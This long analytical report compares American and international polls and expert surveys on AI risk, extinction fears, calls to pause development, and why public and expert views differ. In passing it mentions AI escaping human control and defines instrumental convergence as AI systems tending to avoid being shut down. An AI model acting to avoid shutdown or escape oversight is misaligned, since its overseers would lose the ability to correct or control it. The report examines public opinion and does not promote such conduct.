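The results also depend on which answers a headline counts. If we count only the strongest answers, Quinnipiac's figure is 38%, Politico's is 37% (almost certain or significant), ABC's is 33% and The Argument's is 27%. These are much closer together than 73% and 27%. The questions still differ, but around a third of Americans seem to take the danger very seriously, and another quarter to a third are worried to some degree. Politico's "moderate" is the hardest answer to interpret, because people with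 no firm view often choose the middle of a scale. Without it, those who see a serious risk would be a minority in that poll.

The ABC poll asked people to rate several risks, and 33% saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for it eliminating many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% for greater economic inequality. If ABC had instead asked for the one or two main dangers, many of the 33% would probably have picked hacking or jobs, and the figure for extinction would have been far lower.

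Pollsters have known about these problems for years. In a 2023 poll, YouGov first asked how likely AI and eight other possible causes were to lead to extinction. It then asked about concern only if the person hadn't called extinction by AI impossible, so that nobody had to assume the danger was real. YouGov had also moved the question because earlier questions about a pause might have made people more negative.

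Even a careful question can get answers that people haven't thought through. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) describes a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo, in which 61% also said AI would probably never surpass human intelligence. If more than half expected destruction, at least a tenth of respondents must have given both answers. The two answers are compatible if people imagine a fairly stupid machine in charge of weapons, or a person using AI to do the damage. But some respondents may simply have agreed with whatever statement they were shown.

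### People or machines?

Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The second worry is closer to the fear that self-improving AI will escape human control, but more than a third of the public may share that fear, because people who chose the first answer could also be worried about the second.

A poll that makes people pick one of two dangers, AI models harming people on their own or people misusing them, doesn't measure how many worry about each. For CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults between September 16 and 18 and asked about the two separately. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would misuse them.

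The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

### Slow down, pause or stop?

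Most Americans want AI development to be slower, but the share who want it to stop depends on the alternatives they are offered.

AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI development, and 64% said it was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Politico asked what should be done, offering a choice between two policies with a reason for each: 48% wanted to pause development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted to continue for the benefits, and 22% didn't know.

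Quinnipiac offered four options for what US companies should do. Thirty percent of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS also found that people wanted to slow development but not stop it. Politico didn't offer slowing down as an option, so people who wanted that had to choose between pausing, continuing, and saying they didn't know. Some of the 48% who chose a pause would probably have accepted a slowdown instead.

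Proposals get more support when polls ask about them one at a time. In the 2025 survey sponsored by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety was proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third must have supported both, perhaps wanting a pause first and regulated development afterwards. The results don't show which they would have chosen if they had to pick one.

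In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a more neutrally worded question about a pause and found 51% in support, 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure. YouGov's versions of the question had found 58% to 61% in support and 19% to 23% opposed. Among people who took a side, support was 67% in the Rethink Priorities survey and roughly 72% to 76% in YouGov's. The neutral option therefore explains only part of the gap, and the gentler wording may explain some of the rest.

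The most lopsided result came from the least informative question. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which eight in ten favored developing AI carefully to manage the risks and two in ten favored developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters who were happy with the current pace had no obvious answer to choose, and few people oppose being careful.

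### Which futures do people want?

*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which asked just over 2,000 adults about futures that AI companies describe as a success. Sixty-five percent rejected a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. Fifty-nine percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. Fifty-eight percent said they would press a button that would stop AI from advancing.

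That is almost twice the 30% who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll, and the difference is again probably due to wording. The button question offers no option to slow down and no condition about safety tests, and pressing the button in a survey has no real consequences.

Teslo argues that people are rejecting AI that works as its makers hope, not only AI that goes wrong. If so, preventing disasters would not be enough to win the public over. However, many people might take a "world without work" to mean unemployment, and a world run by superintelligent AI is close to what others mean by a disaster. People also like some of what the companies promise, as CBS found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI. Teslo limits her conclusion to AI's social and economic effects.

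### Did the September news change minds?

The autumn polls followed alarming news. According to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), a researcher had just quit Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei then called on leading US companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported him. Only 26% of respondents to the Politico poll dismissed such warnings as a marketing stunt.

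Polls were already producing similarly high figures well before this news. In October, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control, about the same share as in August 2025. Quinnipiac's figures on harm and good hardly changed between March and September. In February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and AP-NORC's figure in September was 64%.

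In a July 2023 poll described in Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023), about three in four Democrats and Republicans already thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The think tank behind the poll favours a cautious approach to AI, but its result is very close to Quinnipiac's 73%.

None of these pollsters asked the same question about survival immediately before and after the September news, so they could have missed a short-lived spike. Small differences between polls don't reliably show such effects. In early May 2026, 71% of respondents told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. About three weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked a similar question, and 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents agreed, so the overall share must have been below 71%. Different wording or chance could explain the drop as easily as a change in opinion.

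### Why worry doesn't become a priority

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent of voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction was likely put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of all other voters. These figures are rounded, so the true gap could be a little larger or smaller, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make surprisingly little difference to whether voters treat it as a leading political issue.

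The claim in Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far. The pollsters didn't ask when extinction might happen, and some voters may put the cost of living ahead of a danger that seems decades away. Others may feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, compared AI to *The Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control it. His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Someone like him might name jobs or the economy as his top issue partly because of AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers.

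The low ranking is also a reason not to take every answer about extinction literally. People can tick "likely" in a second without committing to anything. Similarly, the eight in ten who want the government to keep AI under human control could call as many goals important as they liked, and didn't have to rank them against health care or crime. About half also called promoting technological innovation important.

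Many people also expect AI to harm society more than themselves. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, while 49% said it was bad for them personally and 50% said it was good. Quinnipiac found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, but 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* reports that chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026.

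The Argument's poll came before September, when AI became more prominent in the midterm campaign, so more voters may rank it highly now.

### Parties, ages and countries

Democrats are more worried than Republicans, although majorities of both (76% and 54%) think AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In YouGov's polling in May and June, the gap between the parties was only five points. Some Republicans may have followed Donald Trump, who opposed a slowdown and called the warnings a "hoax", but the difference between the two polls could also reflect their different samples and methods.

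Most Democrats and most Republicans are concerned about AI, but Democrats are more likely to be very concerned. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were very or somewhat concerned, a gap of 11 points. The gap was 21 points for those who were very concerned, at 49% and 28%. In the Politico poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The two groups differed more over a pause. Harris voters preferred one by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly split, at 44% to 40%.

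Age makes less difference than Pew's figures on young adults might suggest. In an ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. But in Quinnipiac's March poll, the youngest adults were no more likely than baby boomers to be very concerned. Polls on the pace of development conflict. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, while YouGov found that adults under 45 were more likely than older people to be content with the pace.

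Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain the same questions as in the United States, on the same days in September. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, says that 45% to 51% in each of the six countries supported a pause, while 31% to 40% wanted to continue. Support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany, according to Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Americans differed mainly in being more likely to think this almost certain (17%, compared with an average of about 11% in the other five countries). All six countries are wealthy Western democracies, so the poll is no guide to opinion in China or India.

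## How do the public and AI experts differ when they are asked the same questions?

AI experts are far more hopeful than the American public about what AI will do for work, medicine and the economy, but they trust AI companies and the government about as little as the public does. The best evidence is two surveys from 2024 in which Pew Research Center asked both groups the same questions. Pew didn't ask about self-improving AI or human extinction. Other researchers have asked experts about catastrophes, and the results depend heavily on whom they count as an expert.

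### Pew's paired surveys

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of a representative sample of 5,410 American adults, surveyed in August 2024, with those of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, surveyed between August and October. The experts had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them.

| Answer | Public | Experts |
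|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the country over the next 20 years | 35% | 15% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| AI is more likely to benefit me than harm me | 24% | 76% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
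| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 21% | 69% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 44% | 84% |
| AI will have a positive effect on elections | 9% | 11% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 55% | 57% |
| The government won't go far enough in regulating AI | 58% | 56% |

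Uncertainty among the public explains little of the gap between the public and experts. A third of adults weren't sure whether AI would help or harm them personally, compared with 9% of experts. But among people who expected either help or harm, 36% of the public and 84% of experts expected help. This gap of 48 points is only slightly smaller than the 52-point gap when everyone is included.

Most experts (73%) said AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. When asked about the number of jobs, 39% expected fewer, 33% expected little difference and only 19% expected more. Some experts apparently think AI will improve how people work but also reduce the number of jobs.

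Experts were also more pessimistic than the public about some occupations. Sixty-two percent expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of adults, and 38% expected fewer jobs for lawyers, compared with 23%. The difference over truck drivers may be because experts think AI is more capable. Half of the experts, but only 19% of the public, thought AI would already do better than a professional at driving someone from one place to another. A belief that AI is very capable could lead someone to expect both better medical care and fewer driving jobs.

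Pew Research Center's question about major harm to humans within 20 years was the closest it came to asking about catastrophe. Pew's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* reports that half of the experts and two-thirds of the public thought such harm at least somewhat likely, including the 30% of experts and 32% of adults who called it "somewhat likely". Another 46% of experts thought it unlikely, compared with 18% of adults. Pew didn't define "major harm", so one person may have been thinking of lost jobs and another of a war.

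### Where the two groups agree

Both groups were pessimistic about AI's effect on politics and news. 61% of experts expected AI to have a negative effect on elections, compared with 50% of the public. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), 70% of experts and 66% of the public were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions.

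The public and experts were about equally likely to want more personal control over AI, but only because a quarter of the public weren't sure. Among people with an opinion, 74% of the public wanted more control, compared with 60% of experts. Overall, 38% of experts were comfortable with the control they had, twice the public's 19%.

The public and the experts agreed more about regulation. Excluding those who weren't sure, 73% of the public and 67% of the experts worried more about too little regulation than too much. Sixty-two percent of adults and 53% of experts had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, although they answered before the change of administration in January 2025. Similar shares, 59% and 55%, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Many experts must therefore expect good results from AI despite having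 little confidence in the companies that develop it.

### Who answered as an expert?

Nobody keeps a register of AI experts, so Pew Research Center made its own list from conference authors and speakers. Its *Methodology* names 21 conferences from 2023 and 2024, including NeurIPS and other large research meetings, as well as a summit on AI in finance and a conference on fairness and accountability. Pew identified 8,377 authors and speakers who appeared to live in the United States and found email addresses for 7,933 of them. The final completion rate was 12%, after Pew rewrote the invitation and added a $25 gift card.

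Only 3% of the people Pew Research Center approached for its public panel answered this survey, counting earlier refusals and dropouts. Pew can weight their answers to match the adult population, but it can't do this for the experts' answers. In *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence*, the researcher Brian Kennedy says the expert results represent only the experts who responded.

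Two-thirds of those experts worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company. Forty percent were students, 40% were under 30, and 74% were men. On the podcast page for his interview with Pew's Eileen Yam, Rob Wiblin describes the experts as people building AI systems and presents the results as a gulf between the public and "Silicon Valley". This is misleading because only about a fifth of the experts worked for a company.

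The size of the gap depends partly on the gender mix of the expert sample. Among the experts, 63% of men but 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If half the sample had been women, and they had answered like the women who took part, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, and the gap with the public would have been about 33 points instead of 39. That would still be a large gap. Even expert women were more hopeful than men in the general public, of whom 22% expected a positive effect.

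Where experts work makes a bigger difference on the question of trust. Sixty percent of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, close to the public's 59%, compared with 39% of experts at companies. McClain and colleagues describe the public and experts as sharing this scepticism, but company experts differed from the public by 20 points. Company experts were also somewhat more hopeful about AI's effect on the country, at 63% compared with 55% of university experts.

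### A gloomier comparison

A newer comparison again found practitioners more hopeful than the public, but much less hopeful than Pew's experts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed members of the public, as well as academics and company staff who work on AI. Loakman and Lin collected the answers in 2025 and published the results in November 2026. After removing unsuitable responses, they had 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe.

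Eighty-three percent of the public and 46% of practitioners thought AI's current effect on society was negative. Asked about the longer term, such as the next ten years, 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners expected a negative effect, while 10% of the public and 33% of practitioners expected a positive one. Given a list of areas that included healthcare, education and research, 56% of the public and 21% of practitioners didn't think AI did more good than harm in any of them.

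Loakman and Lin also asked whether AI companies should be allowed to train models on publicly available material without explicit consent. Ninety percent of the public and 64% of practitioners were opposed, while 4% of the public and almost a third of practitioners were in favour. Most practitioners were opposed even though, as the paper points out, they have more to gain from easy access to data.

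In Loakman and Lin's survey, half of the practitioners expected AI to harm society, while 15% of Pew's experts expected it to harm the country. But Pew asked about a period twice as long and offered "equally positive and negative" and "not sure" as answers, while Loakman and Lin used a five-point scale labeled only at the ends. Someone with mixed feelings might have chosen the balanced answer in Pew's survey but a mildly negative number on the scale.

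Recruitment probably matters more. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and the survey-exchange site SurveySwap, and asked them to pass the survey on. People with strong feelings about AI are more likely to click on a survey link. Thirty percent of the public respondents worked in technology outside AI, though their answers didn't differ significantly from the rest.

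The paper criticises Pew for a "substantial response bias" because Pew surveyed members of a standing panel. But Pew recruits that panel by choosing home addresses at random, which protects it from the self-selection that affects a survey with an open link. The new survey is useful confirmation that practitioners are more hopeful than the public, but it is a poor measure of the size of that gap.

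It also defines an expert differently from Pew. People classified themselves as practitioners, and Loakman and Lin dropped those who rated their general or technical knowledge of AI below 3 out of 5, which helped reduce the group from 102 to 76. Self-ratings were a poor guide to knowledge in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, though they may be more reliable among people who can also name a job in the field.

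### How the definition changes the answer

Three other surveys asked experts about catastrophic risk but did not ask a matching sample of the public. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published peer-reviewed work in one of six leading research venues in the previous year. The survey therefore left out most people who study AI's social effects or use it in business.

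For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 answers. Most of those invited were NeurIPS authors. Field also invited PhD students, a few professional contacts, and AI safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 international experts, conducted in late 2025. Participants in a Delphi study give anonymous ratings over several rounds, read each other's reasons, and can revise their ratings between rounds.

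| Survey | Who counted as an expert | An answer about serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | Authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences | 20% thought major harm to humans extremely or very likely within 20 years |
| Loakman and Lin | Academics and company staff who rated their own knowledge at 3 or more out of 5 | 51% expected a negative long-term effect on society |
| Grace and colleagues | Authors at six leading research venues | 38% to 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction |
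| Field | People with a published paper or at least a year's experience in machine learning | 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated |
| Saeri and colleagues | International specialists in a Delphi panel | On average, a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 risks |

The surveys in this table measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other, even though a newspaper could use them to report either that few experts expect serious harm or that experts see a high risk of catastrophe. McClain and colleagues counted how many people thought harm was very likely. Someone who saw a 10% chance of extinction would probably not have called it very likely, but would count among the worried researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

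The Delphi study, whose result looks the most alarming, defines a catastrophe broadly. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses would qualify, so a very expensive cyberattack could count even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm at each level may not be equally bad.

The panel considered 24 risks and gave each a chance of catastrophe above 5%. If the risks were independent, 18 chances of 10% and six of 5% would add up to an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The risks overlap heavily, so the panel's combined figure would be lower, but it seems unlikely that most members believed the chance was anywhere near 89%. As in polls of the public, asking about risks one at a time may have pushed the figures up. Saeri and colleagues warn against treating the numbers as calibrated forecasts.

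Wording affects experts' answers too. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. Other researchers were asked about the automation of every occupation, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. The two answers should have been close, since occupations are made up of tasks, but they were 69 years apart. The 2047 forecast was also 13 years earlier than the one from the previous survey, conducted only a year before. The 2023 results date from shortly after the arrival of ChatGPT and may be a poor guide to opinion in late 2026.

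Field's survey shows how much experts differ among themselves. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 on whether people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, and the other two groups averaged just under 3. Field describes two clusters of belief, in which people see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent.

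Every average in the safety researchers' column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers had also come through a single fellowship. People choose to work on AI safety partly because they are worried about AI, so they are likely to be more concerned than other researchers.

Many of the experts knew little about research on these dangers. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being shut down. According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but in the results, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so at least 37% knew something about it. The 37% figure is safer to quote, and it still means that most of the group knew at most the name of a basic argument in the debate.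 A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only its name.

The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with AI safety concepts, but learning about these concepts may not be what made others worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and a person can understand an argument without knowing its technical name. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with terms outside safety. For example, about four in ten knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a topic from machine learning courses.

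Despite these divisions, 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% called the risks overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They may think the danger is real but that others exaggerate it.

### Are the people closest to the most capable systems more alarmed?

Experts in general are hopeful about AI's everyday effects, while many people at frontier developers sound alarmed about where self-improvement is heading. Most of the researchers interviewed in 2025 put the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, and many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly fear their own unreleased models. This contrast could give the impression that people become more worried the closer they get to the most capable AI.

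The surveys give little support for such a simple rule. In Pew's data, experts at companies were more hopeful than those at universities, and they trusted companies more. In Field's, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to think catastrophic risks were overstated. But "industry" includes banks, software firms and small start-ups, and frontier developers employ only a tiny share of the people who work on AI. Neither survey reports their employees' answers separately, so the rule could still be true of those employees.

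The evidence about frontier developers comes from interviews, news reports and the companies' own warnings. Most of the interviewees didn't work at those companies, and employees who speak to journalists may be more worried than their colleagues. Nobody has published a survey about self-improvement that randomly sampled the thousands of staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The experts' answers may also be out of date, because Pew surveyed them in 2024, before most of the progress that alarmed people at the companies. The public's overall level of concern has hardly changed since then, but there is no matching update for the experts. Academics who were hopeful in 2024 might be much less so now, and part of the apparent difference between them and company staff would then exist only because the two groups gave their views in different years.

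These surveys never asked the public and experts the same question about self-improvement. Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities" at 21.5% over five years, and this risk had the highest average severity rating in their study. The category includes AI that develops AI, deception, weapons design, hacking and several other abilities, so the figure isn't an estimate for self-improvement alone. The Future of Life Institute's poll asked the public about self-improvement only as a possible reason not to develop superhuman AI, and didn't ask for a probability.

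In their survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. The researchers thought progress would have slowed least with half the researcher effort or half the progress in algorithms, and most with half the fall in the cost of computing. This suggests indirectly that ordinary researchers in 2023 might have been sceptical that a huge workforce of AI systems doing research would transform the field. However, suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%, so some had probably misunderstood the question.

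Public and expert views on extinction are just as hard to compare, because public polls mostly offer words such as "likely" or "concerned", while researchers usually give percentages. Researchers and a general audience have both answered one question in almost the same form, which asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Among 1,321 of the researchers surveyed in 2023, the median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%, pulled up by a minority with very high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard University gave an average of 50.5% before it began. These people can't represent the public, because they had chosen to attend an event about the subject. They also answered more than two years after the researchers and picked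 from ranges instead of writing in a number.

Experts can also be both hopeful and alarmed, so it is misleading to sort them into optimists and pessimists. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists, or about a third of all the researchers, still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

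## Why do the views differ, and does information change them?

The public and experts differ in what they know about AI, what they care about, and how AI is likely to affect their lives. Information can change people's views, though not always in the direction experts expect. After a weekend of balanced briefing and discussion, the share of people who saw AI as positive rose by four to nine percentage points in four countries. A Harvard audience became more worried after a talk about the danger of extinction.

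### The deficit model and its critics

Scientists and officials often blame public opposition to a technology on ignorance. Social scientists call this the deficit model, because it assumes that people lack knowledge and would agree with the experts if they had it. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, came close to this view when he said that a "fearful public" had too often "failed to fully grasp the potential for innovation" coming from scientists (quoted in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI*, 2025).

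*Visions, values, voices* (2025), a UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation report on a survey of 4,260 AI researchers, found that they tend to have a deficit model of the public, meaning that they attribute public doubts to a lack of knowledge. A researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. She said people had nuanced views about what AI might mean for society, and that these views didn't depend on technical knowledge.

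The best-known critic of the deficit model is the British sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in north-west England after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986. Radioactive rain had fallen on their hills, and the government banned them from selling sheep. Officials expected the ban to last about three weeks because scientists had assumed the wrong type of soil, but on some farms it lasted for years. The scientists had also ignored what the farmers knew about their land and animals. Wynne argued that the farmers understood the situation well enough and distrusted the scientists because of how the scientists had behaved.

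If the deficit model is right about AI, people who know more should worry less, and teaching the public should bring its views closer to the experts'. If Wynne is right, people will judge AI partly by the record of those in charge of it, and an explanation from a company they distrust won't reassure them much.

Some evidence fits the deficit model. In Britain, 56% of people who have never used AI see it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of weekly users, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*. But people who dislike AI are less likely to use it. If using AI reduced worry by 30 points, the 16-point rise in chatbot use among Americans between 2024 and 2026 should have cut overall concern by up to five points. Pew found no fall, although bad news about AI could have cancelled out the effect.

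Other evidence links knowledge to greater caution about AI. High scorers on Bryson Gillette's knowledge test wanted stricter limits on AI than low scorers did. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. They also cite one in which people with more technical skill trusted AI more. Both findings could be true, since a person can trust a chatbot to answer questions and still worry about how the technology will develop.

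Judged by researchers' own opinions, the public also seems to know more about AI's dangers than the deficit model suggests. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compared the 4,260 researchers with the British public. From a list of possible harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about benefits. 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

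The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year after the British public did, and because only about 5% of those invited completed the survey. Still, if the public lacks information, it is probably information about what AI could do for them. It is also possible that AI will do less for the public than for the researchers.

### Dread, control and who gains

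In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while risk experts put it twentieth. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year. Laypeople also considered whether a danger was new, whether it could kill many people at once, whether they could control it, and whether those who faced the risk also got the benefits.

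Psychologists group these qualities into "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Dangers that rank high on both are very likely to be debated publicly, according to *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015). Self-improving AI would probably rank high on both, since it is new, hard to observe from outside the companies, and potentially catastrophic. Slovic's work therefore predicts that people would still worry about it after hearing that an expert thinks disaster is unlikely.

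Experts on nuclear power could point to accident records and engineering estimates. Nobody has comparable records for AI that builds its own successors, so experts have a weaker claim to know the true risk, and people who worry about losing control of such AI aren't ignoring statistics.

Brauner and colleagues used Slovic's methods to study AI. They gave 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts short descriptions of things AI might do, such as creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 descriptions for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The two groups largely agreed about AI making medical diagnoses and about criminals using AI, but disagreed about AI deciding legal cases or making political decisions.

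When judging the overall value of a development, experts also gave its risks less weight relative to its benefits than the public did. In a hypothetical example, two people both rate an AI system 6 out of 10 for benefit and 5 for risk. One counts risk half as much as benefit and gives the system an overall score of 3.5, while the other counts risk one and a half times as much as benefit and gives it −1.5. They agree on the facts but disagree about whether the system is a good idea, so more information about it might not resolve their disagreement.

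Some people know about self-improving AI and object to who controls it. In April 2026, YouGov had an AI interviewer ask 1,184 American volunteers what they would tell the heads of the largest AI companies. One woman aged 55 or over said she believed in AI and had seen its uses in medicine. She also said that AI was already starting to write its own code, and that she didn't want people like Elon Musk and Sam Altman deciding how she should live. The volunteers didn't represent the whole population, but her answer is an example of a worry that a better explanation of AI wouldn't remove.

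Views also depend on who gains from AI. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* describes a British survey in which 56% of employers said AI was mainly assisting workers and 12% said it was mainly replacing them, compared with 24% and 32% of the public. While 86% of employers had noticed at least a modest rise in productivity, 47% of workers who use AI said it hadn't made them better or worse at their jobs. Among employers, 22% had already cut jobs or hiring because of AI, which an employer might see as a gain in efficiency but an employee probably would not. Employers may also know more, since they can see how their own companies use AI.

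### Distrust of the people in charge

People judge AI differently depending on who is developing it. In a late 2025 survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland, 57% had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies such as Google and OpenAI and less than 2% for social media companies (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

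Distrust can explain why companies find it hard to reassure people, but not the whole gap between the public and experts. The university experts Pew surveyed trusted companies as little as the public did, yet 55% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 17% of the public. Perhaps distrust matters less to people who understand the technology and expect to have some influence over it.

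### Careers in AI

Experts have more to gain from AI than most people do, but a company salary explains little of their optimism. In Pew's surveys, experts at companies were only slightly more hopeful than those at universities, and both groups were far more hopeful than the public. This comparison doesn't rule out self-interest, because enthusiasm about AI also brings academics grants and jobs.

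People who choose to study AI probably liked it already. Testing this properly would require asking students about AI before they choose a subject and again years later. Many AI safety researchers, by contrast, were probably worried about AI before they entered the field, which may be why experts disagree so strongly about catastrophic risks.

AI experts are more likely than the public to see large benefits from AI, but many also see large risks, which we might not expect if they had simply talked themselves into liking it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bao, Calice and Brossard in which about 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were mainly positive, compared with 4% of the public.

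### News coverage

News coverage can influence which dangers people think about, even if it doesn't change what they believe about each one. Brauner and colleagues cite an analysis of newspaper headlines which found that AI coverage increased and became more negative after ChatGPT launched. Public concern in the United States jumped in the same period. But millions of people also tried ChatGPT in those months, so the coverage may not have caused the jump.

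News coverage of extinction doesn't match what most researchers worry about. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. About 11% named malicious use and 7% named jobs. Researchers could give only one answer, so some of the other 97% may also take existential risk seriously. Still, people who learn about AI from the news may get a misleading idea of what worries researchers most.

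Stories about extinction probably didn't start the public's turn against AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that Americans were unhappy about jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction became mainstream news.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics of such warnings often say they distract from problems AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total between February and June 2024. Most participants were in the United States, but one experiment included 1,500 British participants.

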